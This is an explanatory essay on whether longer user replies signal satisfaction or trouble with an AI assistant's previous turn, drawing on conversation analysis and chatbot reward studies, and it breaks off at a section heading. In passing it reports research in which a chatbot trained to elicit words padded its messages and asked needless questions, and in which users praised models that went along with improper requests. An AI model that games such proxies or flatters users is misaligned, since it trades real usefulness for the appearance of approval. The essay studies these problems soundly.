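# Do longer user replies signal satisfaction or trouble? Reply length as evidence about an AI assistant's previous turn

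## How a reply can be evidence about the turn before it

People often respond to an AI assistant's answer by thanking it, asking for more, complaining or changing the subject. Each reply gives some evidence about the answer before it, and its length is the easiest thing to measure because a program can count words without understanding them. Some chatbot builders have read a long reply as a sign of engagement, but research on ordinary conversation gives reasons to read it as a sign of trouble.

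Suppose a user asks for a toast for a sister's wedding, and the assistant writes a funny one about a canoe trip. The user might answer: "This is wonderful, and the line about the canoe trip made me laugh out loud. I'm going to read it to my brother tonight." Or the user might answer: "No, I meant a toast for the lunch with the groom's parents. It should be short, with no jokes, so cut the canoe story." A person can easily tell that the first reply is delighted and the second is a correction, but a word count cannot separate them because each has 24 words.

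This matters because developers learn from their logs, the stored records of conversations. Asking users for ratings can disrupt what they are doing (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*), so researchers look for implicit feedback, which is evidence of a user's judgement in what the user does anyway. They can use it to score an assistant or turn it into a reward signal, the number that a training method tries to raise. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes training directly on users' follow-up messages. Researchers working with the chatbot BlenderBot have tried using reply length itself as the signal, which would give the two toasts the same score.

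### What a next turn displays

Conversation analysis is the study of how people get things done by talking, based on recordings of talk that would have happened anyway. It grew out of lectures that Harvey Sacks began giving in 1964. In *Conversation Analysis*, an overview of the field, Heritage describes its premise as the idea that the job of speech is to deliver actions. A person who hears "Someone just vandalized my car" has to work out whether the speaker is complaining, asking for help or excusing a late arrival. They have to decide at once, because any response will show how they understood it.

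The basic unit is the adjacency pair. Schegloff and Sacks, in *Opening up Closings* (1973), define it as two consecutive utterances by different speakers, where the first calls for a matching type of response. A question calls for an answer, and an offer calls for an acceptance or a refusal. If no response comes, people notice and may attribute the silence to rudeness or inattention. Because the response comes right after the first utterance, the first speaker can also use it to check how the other person took what they said. The second speaker may show that they understood and will go along, that they disagree, or, without realising it, that they misunderstood.

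In *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*, Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson (1974) based a method on the fact that speakers have to show one another, turn by turn, how they have understood the talk so far. An outside observer can inspect the same displays, and so can find out what a turn was doing by looking at how the next speaker treated it. Analysts now call this the next-turn proof procedure.

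Heritage gives an example from a community nurse's visit to a new mother. The baby is chewing on something, and the nurse remarks that he is enjoying it. The father agrees in four words. The mother says that the baby isn't hungry, because he has just had his bottle. She has treated the remark as possible criticism of her parenting. Her longer reply is good evidence of how she took the remark, but it doesn't settle whether the nurse meant it as criticism.

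A short reply can also show a lot. Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, lists what a person can show by answering "How are you?" with "Fine": that the other speaker had probably finished, that the utterance was a question, that it wasn't a yes-or-no question, and that it was a routine enquiry rather than an invitation to tell a story.

Van Burgsteden (2023) warns in *Next-turn proof procedure* that "proof" is too strong a word for this kind of evidence, because speakers can dodge. In one courtroom recording, an attorney suggests to a witness that she knew the defendant was interested in her. After more than a second of silence, she answers only that he had asked how she'd been, which avoids confirming the claim and casts doubt on it. A turn also has a meaning when nobody responds to it. This limit matters especially with assistants, since a user who got what they needed may close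 the window and leave no next turn to inspect.

When someone talks with an assistant, the user usually opens with a request, and the assistant's answer completes the pair of turns. Unless the assistant ended with a question, no reply is due, and whatever the user writes is closer to what Heritage calls a volunteered turn. If the assistant did end with a question, the user's reply may be long because the assistant asked for detail.

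A user's reply can show whether the assistant understood the request. In Heritage's three-step model, one person acts, another responds and so reveals how they understood the action, and only the next turn shows the respondent whether they understood it correctly. A user's reply to an answer is that third step, where the user would naturally correct a misunderstanding, as in "No, I meant a toast for the lunch."

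Conversation analysts call such a correction a repair. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977), use the term for the ways people deal with problems in speaking, hearing or understanding, whether or not anyone made a mistake. A listener who says "huh?" starts a repair, and so does a speaker who stops to search for a name. The wedding toast resembles an exchange that Schegloff analyses from a recording made at a civil defence headquarters. A press officer asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which are open. The engineer starts pointing some out, and the press officer explains that she means the roads, not the shelters. As far as anyone can tell, the engineer had accurately answered a different question.

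Many opening actions allow both a response that goes along with them (accepting, agreeing), which analysts call preferred, and one that does not (refusing, disagreeing), which they call dispreferred. Schegloff and colleagues state explicitly that "preference" refers to how talk is organised, not to the participants' motivations.

Pillet-Shore (2017), in *Preference Organization*, compares two invitations to a woman called Ann. Invited to visit some time, Ann says she would like to, in four or five words and before the other speaker has quite finished. Invited for coffee that same morning, she refuses in about thirty words, calling the offer sweet, doubting that she can make it, and explaining that she is running an ad in the paper and has to stay near the phone. Analysts call the reason she gives an account. The extra words are customary when someone turns down an invitation, so Ann may still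 have wanted the coffee very much.

Pillet-Shore also distinguishes an action from the format in which a speaker delivers it. People can accept after a hesitation and sound reluctant, or refuse flatly and sound rude. The long, hedged, reason-giving format usually goes with refusal, but an analyst who finds it still has to check whether anyone refused.

### Understood, correct or pleasing

A user's reply might be evidence that the user understood the assistant's turn, that the turn was right or useful, or that the user was pleased with it. Any of these can be true without the others. A tenant who asks whether the landlord can keep the deposit may understand the correct answer, "yes", and be furious. A cook who gets a wrong conversion from ounces to grams may thank the assistant and not discover the error until dinner.

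Conversation analysts developed the next-turn procedure to study understanding, and it gives its best evidence about that. It is a weaker guide to correctness, because users often ask when they don't know the answer. Users can say when they are pleased, but they don't always do so, and a reply that pleases them isn't always a good one. In WildChat and LMSYS-chat-1M, two large collections of chatbot conversations, Liu and colleagues found that the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly drawn prompts. When they read through the prompts, they found that users tend to praise a model for going along with an improper request. Those users were pleased and presumably understood the replies, but it would be odd to train an assistant on their approval.

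Treating the three as one also seems to make the labels unstable. Solveo's *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?* describes a study whose researchers used the user's follow-up message to sort exchanges into good, bad and unknown. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, human annotators who judged the quality of the interactions agreed at a kappa of only 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Liu and colleagues' annotators reached 0.70 on a narrower question, whether a user's message contains any feedback on the previous answer. The samples and annotators differed, so the comparison is loose, but the gap is what one would expect if "was this a good exchange?" combines several questions.

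### Reply length and the lengths people confuse with it

Reply length is the number of words in one user reply, while conversation length is the number of turns in the whole conversation. The two need not increase together, since a long conversation may consist of very short complaints. Liu and colleagues labelled the user turns in 109 conversations and found feedback in more than half of users' messages at later turns. Praise was rare. A user still writing at the tenth turn may be enjoying the exchange or still waiting for a usable answer.

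The length of the assistant's own answer has been studied more, and is better known as a topic, because AI models that grade other models' answers tend to favour long ones. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of such AI judges, includes pairs of answers that human annotators rated as tied. When the AI judge picked a winner in these pairs, it picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time, from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports the same tendency in medicine, where doubling the length of an answer was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in the judges' rankings on one set of questions.

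That bias is in how a judge grades the answer. Reply length depends on what the user does next, so a judge that ignored answer length would still not solve the puzzle of the two toasts. But the two lengths can be correlated, because a longer answer may give the user more to respond to. A study that finds long replies after good answers therefore needs to rule out answer length as the explanation.

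### When a feature counts as evidence

A surface feature is anything a program can count in a reply without interpreting it, such as its length, its first word or a repeated phrase. A surface feature is valid evidence about the previous turn only if it meets three conditions.

It must differ in frequency after good and bad turns. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which gives how many times more often the feature appears after a bad turn than after a good one:

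likelihood ratio = (share of bad turns that the feature follows) ÷ (share of good turns that the feature follows)

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 assistant turns are bad by some agreed standard and 800 are good, and that a reply counts as long if it has more than 30 words. If long replies follow 60 of the bad turns (30%) and 120 of the good ones (15%), the ratio of those rates is 2. A ratio of 1 would mean that length carries no information, and a ratio below 1 would make a long reply evidence of a good turn. Before anyone looks at the reply, the odds that a turn was bad are 200 to 800, or 1 to 4. A long reply multiplies those odds by the ratio, making them 2 to 4, which matches the count of 60 bad turns to 120 good ones. So a long reply can double the odds of a bad turn even when two out of three long replies follow good turns.

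The relationship between reply length and turn quality must also hold across users and tasks. Suppose there are 400 turns about code, of which 40 are bad, and 400 turns of personal advice, of which 200 are bad. Users write long replies to 10% of the code turns and 50% of the advice turns, whether the turn was good or bad. Within each task, the ratio of the long-reply rate after bad turns to the rate after good turns is exactly 1. In the pooled data, long replies follow 104 of 240 bad turns and 136 of 560 good ones, for a ratio of about 1.8. The pooled ratio reflects the difference between the tasks, and a developer who relied on it would mark the assistant down for giving advice.

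Finally, the feature must remain valid evidence once training starts to reward or penalize it. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty on the length of its answers. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions held. The researchers proved that no score computed only on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish removing a bias from replacing it with another, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer. The evaluator has to examine the newly trained model's own answers and track several features at once.

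Their experiment concerned the length of answers, but the same problem applies to user replies. A likelihood ratio estimated from old logs is based on answers from assistants that weren't trained to draw long replies. Training for long replies may favour vague wording or needless questions that were too rare in those logs to affect the ratio.

The three views of reply length predict different values of this ratio. If length shows satisfaction, pleased users write more and the ratio is below 1. If length shows trouble, users write more to correct and explain, and the ratio is above 1. If length has no fixed meaning, the ratio can be above or below 1 depending on the task, the user and what the assistant's turn called for, so a single figure for all conversations is of little use.

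## The case that longer replies show satisfaction

The view that long replies show satisfaction predicts a likelihood ratio below 1. Typing a reply takes time, and people mostly spend time where they expect something in return. In a conversation held for its own sake, that is mainly the chatbot's next message. A bored user types "ok" or closes the app, but a user who has enjoyed the last few messages has reason to expect another good one and to give the chatbot something to work with.

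Several chatbot builders have treated longer conversations or longer replies as a sign of engagement. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, rewarded a chatbot for drawing longer conversations and more typed words "since this is a signal of engagement". Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, assumed that people who find a chatbot's responses captivating will talk to it for longer and come back more often. Paranjape, See and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Generation Meets Real People*, built Chirpy Cardinal, a Stanford chatbot whose module for swapping opinions used the length of each user turn to judge whether the user was still interested. If the user said fewer than four words, and none of them signalled agreement,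 another module took over. The exception for agreement covered phrases like "me too", so the builders knew that short replies could also be positive.

### A chatbot rewarded for drawing words

Jaques and colleagues at MIT put more than 40 chatbots online and collected 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a chatbot's response. From these they computed seven rewards and combined them using the weights in the table below. They also trained a separate chatbot on each reward, and one on the upvotes and downvotes users could give manually. Crowdworkers then talked to each chatbot for at least three turns and rated it from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy.

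| Reward | What earned it | Weight in the combined reward | Quality | Total of the five ratings | Votes (standardized) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Positive emotion in the user's reply | 0.142 | 2.47 | 15.40 | 0.09 |
| Questions | Question words and question marks in the chatbot's own message | 0.157 | 2.29 | 14.71 | 0.06 |
| Words elicited | Number of words in the user's reply | 0.148 | 2.11 | 13.70 | 0.06 |
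| Sentiment transition | The user's happiest moment coming after the unhappiest | 0.142 | 2.02 | 13.60 | 0.03 |
| Conversation length | Number of turns, credited mostly to late messages | 0.120 | 2.20 | 13.57 | −0.04 |
| Manual votes | Upvotes and downvotes | not included | 2.14 | 13.00 | −0.03 |
| Laughter | Occurrences of "ha" in the user's reply | 0.153 | 1.96 | 12.98 | −0.15 |
| Semantic similarity | Closeness in meaning between the user's message and the response | 0.138 | 1.93 | 12.43 | −0.02 |

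"Words elicited" is exactly reply length. The conversation-length reward needed a rule for sharing credit among messages, and the researchers gave message *n* in a conversation of *N* turns this amount:

reward = γ^(N − n) × N

The ninth message of a ten-turn conversation gets a reward of 5 and the fifth gets about 0.3 when the discount γ is 0.5. The two length rewards together made up 27% of the combined reward.

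The researchers trained the model offline, using only stored conversations. It learned to estimate how much reward would follow each word it might produce next, and at the end of a message the estimate also accounted for the user's reply. This method tends to overvalue phrases that never occur in the stored conversations, because there is no data to correct those estimates. The researchers therefore penalized the model for straying from the language model it had started as. Without that penalty, a chatbot trained on the combined reward asked a question in every message and padded each one to the maximum length with phrases like "where did you say to me?"

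The chatbot trained on words elicited came third of eight in total rating, ahead of the one trained on users' own votes. This supports the view only slightly, because the margins of error were around 1.5 to 2 points, so most of the differences in the table could be chance, and on quality alone this chatbot came fifth. It also wasn't the best of the group at drawing long replies from new users. The researchers suspected that they had too little data to teach it how, and it mainly learned to be very polite. Its ratings are therefore weak evidence about whether people who write more are happier. The starting model, which had no reward training, had a total of 18.59, higher than any chatbot in the table.

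That last figure comes from the successor study, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020). This time the researchers checked their rewards against users' votes before training on them. They computed 30 candidate rewards on about 45,000 pairs and compared the scores of upvoted, downvoted and unvoted responses. Upvoted responses scored no higher on conversation length. Two candidates measured reply length, one in words and one in characters, but among the rewards based on the user's reply alone, only laughter and sentiment tracked the votes. The final set of eight rewards included none for length.

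This is close to the test needed for the likelihood ratio, because it compares reply length with whether users marked the previous turn as good. Users rarely voted, so the test may have missed a small effect. Still, the researchers initially believed that longer replies showed satisfaction, and they dropped that view after looking at their own users' votes.

### Length as a stand-in for ratings in the Alexa Prize

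The Alexa Prize was Amazon's chatbot competition for university teams. Anyone with an Echo speaker could say "let's chat", talk to a randomly chosen chatbot and rate it from 1 to 5 at the end. The organizers wanted conversations to be long as well as engaging, so the teams had a practical reason to treat length as a measure of quality.

Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon (2018) report in *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* that users rated fewer than half of their conversations with the chatbot Alana, and that some plainly bad conversations got good scores. Alana combined several smaller bots that each proposed a response, and a ranker chose among them. The researchers trained one ranker on ratings and another on conversation length, treating every response in a long conversation as good and every response in a short one as bad. They then tested how often each ranker picked a response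 that a user had explicitly praised over one drawn at random. With 500,000 training examples each, the ratings ranker was correct 84.7% of the time and the length ranker 82.4%. Training on length requires no ratings, so the team could give that ranker up to a million examples, which raised its accuracy to 87%.

This is probably the best result for length in the Alexa Prize work, because a ranker trained without ratings learned to find responses that people praised. The test was fairly easy, though, since a randomly drawn response often doesn't fit the conversation. The team had also removed the longest 5% of conversations before training, partly because some were long only from users repeating themselves.

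The correlations behind the method were mixed. Conversation length correlated with ratings at only 0.11. It correlated at 0.67 with the number of turns containing praise, which encouraged the team, and at 0.49 with the number containing negative feedback. Both counts tend to rise with length whatever the user thinks, because longer conversations have more turns that could contain praise or complaints. The share of turns containing praise would have been a better measure.

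In *Let's Get Personal*, Bowden and Walker (2023) called conversation length a good predictor of conversation quality and used it, alongside ratings, to judge a new feature of their chatbot Athena. The feature asked users playful personal questions, such as whether they would rather own a lion or a gorilla. Three-quarters of users got a version with these questions and the rest got one without. Among conversations of more than six exchanges, the average rating was 3.71 with the questions and 3.78 without, and the average length was about 22 exchanges in both groups. A second trial, with open-ended hypothetical questions, found no significant difference either.

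The improvements they report appear only when they narrow the comparison to conversations that contained the questions. Conversations with at least one "would you rather" question were longer, at 37 exchanges, but their ratings were not significantly higher. Those with at least two lasted 58 exchanges and had an average rating of 4.27, a significant gain. But Athena asked at most one question of each type per topic, so a conversation had to reach a second topic before it could contain two. The comparison is therefore largely between long conversations and ordinary ones. It suggests that people who talked for longer gave higher ratings, but it can't show that the questions caused the longer conversations or the higher ratings.

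### Chai Research and the users who came back

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. Irvine and colleagues had 50 million partial conversations from the app, and labelled a response as engaging if the user went on to send at least *K* more messages. With *K* set to 1, any reply earned the response that label, even a complaint such as "you've forgotten my name again".

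The researchers trained a reward model, a second network that scores responses, to predict this label. The chatbot then wrote several responses, usually four, and sent the highest-scoring one. In live trials, selecting responses this way raised mean conversation length by up to 70%, and the best version raised the share of users still active after 30 days by about 30%. Returning a month later is a better sign of satisfaction than staying for another message, and retention and conversation length generally rose together.

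Irvine and colleagues compared different targets for selecting a chatbot's responses over 30 days, and the target that lengthened conversations most raised retention least. Selecting for responses that would keep the conversation going lengthened conversations by 23.6% and raised retention by 12.1%. Selecting for responses that users wouldn't ask the chatbot to rewrite lengthened conversations by only 3.6% but raised retention by 24.7%. Combining the two targets lengthened conversations by 16.8% and raised retention by 30.3%. These results suggest that conversation length is not a good measure of what brings people back.

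Ratings weren't closely related to conversation length either. When the team selected for responses likely to earn the top rating of four stars, conversations grew by 1.2%, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Length also depended on things other than response quality. Adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3%, and many conversations ended at exactly 70 messages because that was the daily limit for non-paying users.

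### From long conversations to long replies

Most of this evidence concerns the number of turns in a conversation. Neither Chai nor the Alana team reported how many words users wrote in each reply. We could apply their results to a single reply only if we knew that satisfied users write more per turn as well as taking more turns.

It is tempting to link the two through a chain of correlations, but that doesn't work when the correlations are weak. If reply length correlates with conversation length at *a*, and conversation length correlates with ratings at *b*, the correlation between reply length and ratings can lie anywhere in this range:

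ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Suppose *a* is 0.5, an invented figure, and *b* is 0.18, taken from the next study. The range then runs from about −0.76 to 0.94, so it allows almost any value.

Bowden, Juraska and colleagues (2019), in *Entertaining and Opinionated but Too Controlling*, measured conversation length and the length of users' turns in the same set of more than 10,000 conversations with a chatbot called SlugBot. Conversation length correlated with ratings at 0.18. Turn length correlated with ratings at 0.07, which the researchers took as no evidence of a link. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in ratings that each length accounts for, about 3% for conversation length and 0.5% for turn length.

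A defender of the view can point out that Alexa Prize users' turns averaged only three words, which leaves little room for pleased users to stand out by writing more. Some people who tried SlugBot in the laboratory also said they kept their wording simple so that it would understand them. Noise in the Alexa Prize ratings is a weaker defence because, although noise shrinks any correlation, the same ratings still correlated with conversation length.

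SlugBot's most popular activity was telling stories in instalments, each ending with a question like "Right?", so that users could keep the story going with a single word. Conversations with stories had an average rating of 3.62, against 3.12 for those with ordinary chat about a topic. In Athena's trials, "would you rather" questions tended to get short answers, often just the name of one option, while hypothetical questions sometimes drew detailed ones. Conversations with at least two "would you rather" questions were also rated higher, averaging 4.27 against 3.92 for those with at least two hypothetical questions. Bowden and Walker suspect that Athena could interpret short answers more easily and give replies that reflected them.

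Paranjape and colleagues expected talkative users to be happier, partly because an earlier chatbot competition, ConvAI2, had found higher ratings where users wrote longer messages. Ratings of the chatbot Chirpy Cardinal rose with the average length of users' turns up to about 12 characters, or two or three words, and then fell. The researchers warned against reading this as a preference for brevity. Many of the chatbot's questions invited short answers, and it usually handled long ones badly, so talkative users may have had worse conversations. This explanation is reasonable, so the result isn't evidence for or against the general view that longer replies show satisfaction. Still, a developer who had rewarded Chirpy Cardinal for getting long replies would have favored conversations with its less satisfied users.

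The most careful measurements of users' own turns come from the same Stanford group. In *Effective Social Chatbot Strategies for Increasing User Initiative*, Hardy, Paranjape and Manning (2021) varied what the chatbot said to see what would encourage users to steer the conversation more. Users replied with an average of 3.55 words after a question and 4.36 words, or 23% more, after a statement with no question. Statements of personal opinion drew the longest replies, at 4.61 words. Replies were also longer when the chatbot answered a third of users' turns with only a brief acknowledgement, such as "oh wow", but doing so every time worked less well.

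Hardy and colleagues used reply length as a measure of initiative. To check it, they labelled 245 turns by hand for how far the user was directing the conversation, and found that average length rose with initiative. They hoped that more initiative would also mean a better experience, but Amazon's rules prevented them from asking users about it. When they removed all the questions from several parts of the chatbot, replies grew by about 6%, conversations stayed at around 21 turns, and ratings fell slightly. They thought ratings might have fallen because the chatbot wasn't designed for users who took the lead.

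Taking the initiative isn't clearly a sign of satisfaction, either. Paranjape and colleagues found that when users said yes or made small acknowledgements, ratings were generally higher than when they gave commands or asked open questions. They suggested this may be because people take the initiative when they dislike where the conversation is going.

All of these chatbots ran between 2017 and 2023 on models far weaker than current assistants, and the Alexa users were speaking, which takes less effort than typing. A better chatbot might well get long replies from happy users because it could make use of them. These studies neither support nor rule out that possibility.

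### Whether annoyed users leave

People also put effort into complaining. The user who wrote 24 words to explain that the toast was for a different lunch expected a usable toast in return. The effort argument shows that people who write long replies expect the next turn to be worth the effort, which can be as true of someone correcting a mistake as of someone who is delighted.

Social chat is voluntary. Users don't need anything from a chatbot that talks about dinosaurs, so they have little to gain by correcting it, and they can simply stop if it annoys them. Those who stay and write at length should therefore mostly be enjoying the conversation.

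Suppose, as a made-up example, that there are 100 bad turns and 100 good ones. After the bad turns, 60 users leave, 20 write a long reply and 20 write a short one. After the good turns, 10 leave, 27 write a long reply and 63 write a short one. Long replies follow 20% of bad turns and 27% of good ones, so the likelihood ratio of bad to good is about 0.74, and a long reply is evidence of a good turn. This happens because so many annoyed users leave, even though those who stay are more likely than satisfied users to write at length (50% against 30%).

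But in that example, the evidence of a good turn is that the user replied at all. Short replies follow 20 bad turns and 63 good ones, so a short reply is better evidence of a good turn than a long one is. If annoyed users leave, a developer has a reason to count continued conversation as a good sign, as Chai did. That isn't a reason to reward a 40-word reply more than a four-word one, which is what rewarding reply length does.

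Annoyed users don't always leave, either. Some of Alana's users stayed and repeated themselves, and some of the Stanford chatbot's users told it that it asked too many questions. Users of Chai's app could press a button to get a different response, which takes less effort than writing a complaint and less resolve than quitting. The crowdworkers who rated the MIT chatbots had to stay for a minimum number of turns.

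The argument that longer replies show satisfaction is weakest for an assistant that people use to get something done. A user who needs a spreadsheet formula by noon and gets a broken one won't get a working one by leaving, but may get it by writing two more sentences about what went wrong.

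## The case that longer replies show trouble

If long replies are a sign of trouble, the likelihood ratio is above 1. Research on human conversation suggests two separate reasons why trouble would make replies longer. First, people who refuse or disagree usually soften it and give a reason out of tact, while people who agree can simply say so. Second, clearing up a misunderstanding takes information. The user with the broken spreadsheet formula has to explain what went wrong, even if they don't care about being polite.

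### The parts of a refusal

Analysts have compared Ann's two replies to her friend Bella since at least 1979. Her acceptance was just "I would like to". Her refusal of coffee has four parts, leaving out hesitations and a repeated "and":

| Part of the refusal | What Ann said | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Preface | "Well" | 1 |
| Appreciation | "that's awfully sweet of you" | 5 |
| Hedged refusal | "I don't think I can make it this morning" | 9 |
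| Account | That she was running an ad in the paper and had to stay near the phone | 15 |

The refusal alone would have taken six words, "I can't make it this morning", only two more than the acceptance. The hedge adds three words, and the other 21 are for warning Bella, thanking her and explaining.

As Pillet-Shore describes it, "well" signals to Bella that the answer won't be straightforward, and the thanks delay the refusal a little longer. Ann then says she can't come, not that she doesn't want to. Most explanations for refusals likewise cite circumstances.

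The comparison isn't controlled, because the invitations also differ. Agreeing to visit "some time" commits Ann to nothing, while accepting coffee that morning might have led her to ask what time to come or whether to bring anything. One pair of replies can show what goes into a long refusal, but not how often refusals are longer than acceptances.

### Agreement, disagreement and self-criticism

Pomerantz (1984), in *Agreeing and Disagreeing with Assessments*, described a similar pattern in how people respond to assessments, or statements of what a speaker thinks of something. If one person says it's a beautiful day, the other usually agrees at once and may go further by calling it gorgeous. People who disagree tend to wait, or to start with "well" or a partial agreement such as "yes, but".

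A speaker waiting for an answer may respond to the silence alone. In one of Pomerantz's examples, a speaker asks whether a place has a good cook. Nobody answers for 1.7 seconds, so the speaker asks, "Nothing special?" The other person answers "No" and explains that everybody takes turns. That "no" agrees with the revised question, though it would have disagreed with the original.

Pomerantz also found that the preference for agreement reverses after self-criticism. When someone says "I'm so stupid", a friend will normally disagree promptly and plainly, while people who do agree tend to hold back or soften their agreement. Delays and hedges therefore go with whichever response is harder on the other person, whether that is agreement or disagreement.

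This matters for assistants because they often apologize. Suppose an assistant writes, "Sorry, that first draft was clumsy." A contented user might disagree briefly, saying "No, it was fine." A discontented one might agree at length, saying "Well, yes, the opening was a bit stiff, and I'm not sure the joke about the dentist works." In this invented case, a program looking for signs of trouble would classify both replies correctly if it used length and incorrectly if it used disagreement.

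### How 195 telephone responses began

Kendrick and Torreira (2015), in *The Timing and Construction of Preference*, tested these patterns on a larger scale. They searched 185 recorded telephone calls and collected 195 responses to requests, offers, invitations, proposals and suggestions. They counted a response as a preferred action if any part of it accepted what the other person had put forward, and counted all others as dispreferred, including replies that changed the subject or proposed something different. They ignored hesitations and timing when sorting the responses, so the results didn't follow from the definitions. A research assistant independently sorted a fifth of the responses and matched their classification 87% of the time.

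By this count, 123 responses (63%) were preferred and 72 (37%) were dispreferred. The researchers then looked at how each response began and reported the percentages in the table below, along with most of the probabilities in its last column. The likelihood ratios and the probability of 0.62 are calculated from their figures.

| How the response began | Share of dispreferred actions | Share of preferred actions | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the action was dispreferred |
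|---|---|---|---|---|
| With "well" | 29.2% | 4.9% | 6.0 | 0.78 |
| With "uh" or "um" | 19.4% | 5.7% | 3.4 | 0.67 |
| With "well", "uh", "um" or an audible in-breath | 65.2% | 23.6% | 2.8 | 0.62 |
| With none of these | 34.8% | 76.4% | 0.5 | 0.21 |

A ratio of 6 is large for a single word. In this collection it comes from 21 dispreferred and 6 preferred responses that began with "well". The 0.78 in the last column is 21 out of those 27, and it depends on how common refusals are. If only one response in twenty were a refusal, the same ratio would make the chance of a refusal after "well" about 24%. Most of the refusals, 51 of 72, did not begin with "well".

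The ratio also compares refusals with acceptances, not bad invitations with good ones. There was nothing wrong with Bella's offer of coffee. To use "well" as evidence about the quality of the previous turn, we would need to know how often people refuse because the other person did something badly.

### Reluctant acceptances and flat refusals

Kendrick and Torreira also counted how often people accept in the dispreferred format or refuse in the preferred one. They called an acceptance "qualified" if it was conditional, included words like "maybe" or "I think", sounded unenthusiastic, or seemed inadequate to the other speaker. In one call, Emma offers to come and help Margy after she has had her soup and salad. Margy says "Well", pauses, says "Okay" in a low, flat voice and starts to explain what she had wanted. Emma breaks in to ask whether the work has to be done now.

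A flat refusal has an explicit "no" or something equivalent, with nothing to soften it. When Mark asks Nan whether she wants to go to a carnival that night, she says "Oh no", and only after a short silence adds that she is too tired. The 195 responses divide as follows:

| | Preferred format | Dispreferred format |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred action | 87 normal acceptances | 36 qualified acceptances |
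| Dispreferred action | 18 flat refusals | 54 normal refusals |

The dispreferred format appeared in 75% of the refusals and 29% of the acceptances, a likelihood ratio of about 2.6. Of the 90 responses in that format, 36 were acceptances, so even a program that recognized the format perfectly and classified every such response as a refusal would be wrong 40% of the time.

A word count would not identify dispreferred responses perfectly. When Emma invites Nancy to come down and visit, Nancy first responds, "You're a real sweetheart." Kendrick and Torreira count this as dispreferred because Nancy shows appreciation instead of accepting. Her response is four words long, the same length as Ann's "I would like to".

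### What delay can predict

Kendrick and Torreira found only partial support for analysts' long-held view that refusals come late. Most acceptances and most refusals started within the same range, and both were most common about a quarter of a second after the other person finished. The difference appeared after about 700 milliseconds, when a quarter of refusals but only 9% of acceptances had yet to start. These delays are measured up to the first word and include any in-breath.

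Delay was more closely related to format. After only 300 milliseconds, most responses were in the dispreferred format, whether the speaker was accepting or refusing. Qualified acceptances most often started after about half a second. Flat refusals were the fastest of the four types, and a third of them began before the other person had stopped talking. If length works like delay, a long reply would be better evidence that the speaker is being careful than refusing.

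Listeners hear reluctance in a delay. Kendrick and Torreira describe an experiment by Roberts and Francis in which people heard scripted requests, each accepted after a gap of 200 to 1,200 milliseconds. Their ratings of the responder's willingness to help fell significantly when the gap grew from 700 to 800 milliseconds. Delay can also suggest reluctance in writing. *Dispreferred responses when texting* found that replies delayed by more than a minute were much more likely to be a "no".

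How late a reply starts and how long it is are different measures, even if refusals are often both late and long, so these results should not be treated as evidence about length. In *The role of answer content and length when preparing answers to questions*, Corps and Pickering (2024) tested whether longer answers take longer to start. None of their three experiments, taken separately, provided convincing evidence that people were slower to begin answers of several words than answers of one word.

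### Why a tactful reply may not follow a bad turn

Kendrick and Torreira timed responses and sorted their parts, but they didn't count words. Plug (2009) didn't either. In *On tempo in dispreferred turns*, he measured how fast people spoke in 76 dispreferred turns from recordings of Dutch conversation, and found that the part where the speaker refused or disagreed was usually slower than the turn before it. He selected only turns that already had some feature of the dispreferred format, so his collection can't show how often disagreements take that form. Researchers have counted words in a different setting, where people replied to machines that had made errors.

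Plug's examples vary in length. One man, asked whether he has done anything else that week, says "what have I done" twice, with pauses, before answering that he hasn't done much and adding that he has just been through the daily routine. Another man hears a long claim about how news spreads, waits almost three seconds, and disagrees much more briefly, saying only that he thinks it's a bit more complex than that.

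Longer refusals would still not prove that people write more when they are dissatisfied, because a person can also refuse out of generosity. In one of Kendrick and Torreira's calls, Leslie offers Joy some frozen fruit as a small repayment for a favor. Joy says "for goodness' sake" and tells her she doesn't want anything. Accepting might have suggested that she had done the favor for a reward. In Pillet-Shore's example, a host who hasn't had any pie offers a guest the last piece. The guest might want it and still have reason to refuse.

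People may also stop being tactful when they are very annoyed. An account protects the feelings of the person who made the offer, so someone who no longer cares about those feelings can leave it out. The most dissatisfied user might write only "no".

The argument from tact to turn quality has three steps, and the evidence weakens at each one. Long replies are more common in the dispreferred format, that format is more common in refusals, and refusals are more common after bad turns. The middle step can use Kendrick and Torreira's figures of 75% and 29.3%, but the other figures here are invented. Suppose that 80% of replies in the dispreferred format are long, compared with 20% of other replies. The share of long replies is then:

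- after refusing: 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.65
- after accepting: 0.293 × 0.80 + 0.707 × 0.20 ≈ 0.38

Here "after" just means among replies of each type, and the ratio is 1.7. Now suppose that users refuse or disagree after 60% of bad turns and 20% of good ones, and accept or agree otherwise:

- long replies after bad turns: 0.60 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.38 ≈ 0.54
- long replies after good turns: 0.20 × 0.65 + 0.80 × 0.38 ≈ 0.43

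The ratio falls to about 1.25. If one turn in five is bad, a long reply raises the chance that the previous turn was bad from 20% to about 24%. So tact could make long replies a real sign of trouble, but one of little use for judging any particular turn.

The calculation assumes that bad turns lead to long replies only because users are being tactful. Users may also write more because they have to correct a misunderstanding.

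### Correcting a misunderstanding

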